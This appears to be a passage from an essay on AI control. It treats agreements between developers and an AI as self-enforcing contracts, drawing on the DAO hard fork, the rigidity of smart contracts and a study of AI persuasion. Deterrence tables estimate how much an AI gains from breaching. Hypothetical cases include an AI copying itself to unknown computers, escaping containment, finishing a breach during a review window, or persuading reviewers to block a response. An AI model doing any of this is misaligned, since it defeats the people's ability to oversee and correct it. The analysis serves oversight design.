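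That left the option of rewriting the ledger, known as a hard fork. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that "no decision is the right one." The developers asked holders of ether to vote, with one vote per coin. *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) reports that 87.28% of the vote was in favour. The vote only set the default in the main Ethereum software, and anyone running it could choose the other option. But one group of miners that had voted 65% against the fork joined it anyway, because they expected to lose money on a ledger that others would abandon.

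The fork on 20 July moved about 12 million ether into an account from which investors could reclaim their money, and roughly 85% of miners adopted it, according to *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016). The sum was larger than the amount stolen because it included the rest of the fund, which volunteers had rescued using the same flaw. CoinDesk valued the total at $145 million and reported that investors had withdrawn about 43% of it within hours.

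Some opponents kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned it on both ledgers, and the attacker still had the stolen coins on the old one. Those coins were worth around $7 million in September, according to Fortune (2016). Critics also complained that some influential supporters of the fork stood to gain from it because they had invested in The DAO.

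The fund had no built-in override, but the people who ran the computers made one. Developers could do the same with most automatic responses to an AI, so an AI would have good reason to doubt a claim that nobody could stop the response. The fund's improvised override took 33 days and worked only because the ether was still in the offshoot. By analogy, a response that might need reversing should include a waiting period before any part of it becomes permanent.

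The DAO is also a problem for the idea of a narrow override. The mistake was in the fund's program, which Ethereum had run exactly as written, so an inspector who could look only for faulty equipment would have let the attacker keep the money. On the day of the attack, Buterin advised programmers not to put more than about $10 million into a contract unless the community could easily rewrite it if a bug emerged. An agreement with an AI could similarly have no override for small penalties and a broader one for large penalties.

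### What certainty costs

Sklaroff (2017), in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, argues that people who use self-executing contracts gain certainty by giving up useful flexibility. One difficulty is that the parties have to define every condition exactly at the start. An ordinary contract can require a sales agent to make "commercially reasonable efforts" and leave a court to decide what that meant. A program cannot execute such a phrase, and people often can't predict every case well enough to replace it with exact conditions.

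The other drawback arises after a breach. Businesses often accept a late delivery or change the terms verbally, because they want to keep trading and a lawsuit could do more damage than the breach. The option to sue still discourages serious abuse. Sklaroff therefore thinks an enforceable contract, together with the freedom not to enforce it, is worth more than either alone.

The history of electronic data interchange supports this view. Companies have used it since the 1970s to send each other orders automatically, and commentators noted that in forty years nobody had gone to court over a contract formed this way. Some credited the precision of the code, but Sklaroff argues that the companies avoided court because they already trusted each other and could adjust the system as their relationship changed.

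A developer and an AI that deal with each other daily would probably benefit from the same tolerance. But a company can forgive a late delivery because it will survive the loss and could sue next time. A developer whose AI has copied itself to unknown computers may be able to do neither. Flexibility seems most useful for breaches the developer could recover from, and least useful for those that would end its control of the AI.

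An agreement with an AI can also make the response difficult to stop without making it impossible. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017) makes a similar distinction between strong and weak self-executing contracts, based on how hard they are to revoke or change.

### Three designs

The table applies the earlier deterrence formula to three designs. As before, a successful breach is worth 100 to the AI, humans detect 90% of breaches, the AI gains 10 before the response takes effect, and the response reduces its payoff by 50. Compliance is worth 20.

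| Design | What happens if nobody votes | Real breaches answered once detected | Value of breaching | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | Response | 100% | −26 | Yes |
| Response unless a supermajority stops it within a day, with 10% wrongly blocked | Response | 90% | −13 | Yes |
| The same, with half wrongly blocked | Response | 50% | 37 | No |
| Response only after a positive vote, which passes half the time | No response | 50% | 37 | No |

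The AI is still better off complying as long as reviewers wrongly block fewer than about 36% of the responses to real breaches. Humans can therefore use even a fairly fallible review to stop many of the false triggers that a design without an override would let through.

The last two rows give the same result because the AI cares only about how often a response follows. But the voting rule affects how often one does. Suppose six of nine reviewers must agree to change the default, and each judges correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others.

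| Default | Reviewers who vote | Real breaches answered | False triggers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Nine | 99.7% | 91% |
| Response | Six | Over 99.9% | 26% |
| No response | Nine | 91% | 99.7% |
| No response | Six | 26% | Over 99.9% |

If all nine reviewers vote, either rule deters the AI. If three don't vote because they are on holiday, afraid of the consequences or impossible to reach, a rule that requires a vote to start the response answers only about a quarter of real breaches, and a breach is worth 67 to the AI. Under a rule that starts the response unless reviewers vote to stop it, the absences hurt a compliant AI, because three quarters of false triggers still lead to a response. An absent reviewer in effect votes for the default, so the default should be the outcome that does less harm when it is wrong.

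The table of designs also leaves out anything more the AI could gain during the day of review. If its gain rose from 10 to 50 in that time, a breach would be worth 19 to the AI even if the reviewers wrongly blocked only 10% of responses, and an AI with a breakout time of six hours would finish before the review ended. The response should therefore start immediately, and the reviewers should have a day to reverse it.

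### Who should hold the override?

The Soviet general Danilevich doubted that anyone could be found to press the nuclear button, and nobody would have been trying to talk Perimeter's crew out of launching. Under an agreement with an AI, the people who could override the automatic response might have to decide while the AI argued its case. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive an AI can be in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

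In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. An AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

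The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Persuasion also depended more on the number of factual claims than on their accuracy, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

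These were paid survey participants with little at stake, and an engineer looking at the meter readings may be harder to sway. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller with people who knew more about the topic. Most of the AI's effect faded within months, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a later survey, but that would be too late to help reviewers who have one day to decide.

One result was that 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. For a rough calculation, suppose that all nine reviewers correctly believe an AI is in breach, and that the AI has a 48% chance of persuading each one. If the response happens unless six reviewers vote to stop it, the AI must persuade six, and its chance of doing so is 22%. If the response needs six votes to go ahead, the AI must persuade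 only four, and its chance is 71%. A breach is then worth about 1 to the AI under the first rule and 63 under the second, so only the default response deters it.

If the AI persuaded only 34% of reviewers, the same rate as the best human group, its chance of stopping a default response would fall to about 5%. This suggests limiting the AI to one short written statement. Somebody could check its claims and write an answer, and all the reviewers could read both. A compliant AI could still point out a broken meter, but no reviewer would face a long private conversation.

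The reviewers also need to have no stake in the outcome, unlike some supporters of the Ethereum fork. They should come from several organisations, so that a single employer cannot put pressure on them all. An open vote among many people would be harder to influence in private, but may attract few voters. In 2024 a large investor known as Humpy won a vote at Compound, a lending service governed by its token holders, and many of them saw the result as an attack. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) suggests that some holders may have stayed away because voting cost money and the result already looked safe. Somebody then proposed letting a small group of key-holders pass any measure they liked, which could also have been dangerous. The two sides compromised by cancelling both proposals.

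### Automating only the suspension

Another option is to automate the protective suspension and let people decide on any penalty. A suspension that imposes no further loss on the AI is like the earlier restorative response, which made a breach worth 19 and compliance 20. This removes nearly all of the margin for error that the automatic penalty provided. If the AI secured 12 before the suspension instead of 10, it would do better to breach.

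The prospect of a later penalty restores much of the margin. If people impose the loss of 50 half the time, a breach is worth about −4 to the AI. It was worth 37 when the same people had to vote on the whole response and acted half the time. The value is lower now because the suspension stops the AI from finishing the breach while people fail to agree. Renegotiation does less damage for the same reason, and a breach would be worth only 19 even if people forgave every penalty.

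A suspension can still be very disruptive when society depends on the AI. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026) points out that disconnecting one chip is very different from disconnecting a data centre, and that broader shutdowns may cause more collateral damage. But a narrow shutdown may not be enough if an agent has escaped from a contained environment. Before ordering a shutdown, officials may need to know where the incident started, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it has worked. If the suspension is automatic, these questions have to be answered in advance.

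If the suspension also stops the hospitals' systems, people will want to lift it before anyone has read the logs, and an AI can anticipate this. The agreement could therefore suspend the AI's own projects at once and cut off shared services only if reviewers find that the breach has spread to them. It should also specify how each suspension ends. If every suspension lapsed after a day, an AI in breach could get its projects back just by prolonging the argument. But a hospital could stay offline because three reviewers were absent if every suspension lasted until six agreed to lift it. Shared services could instead come back after a day by default, while the AI's own projects stayed suspended until the reviewers had agreed on what happened.
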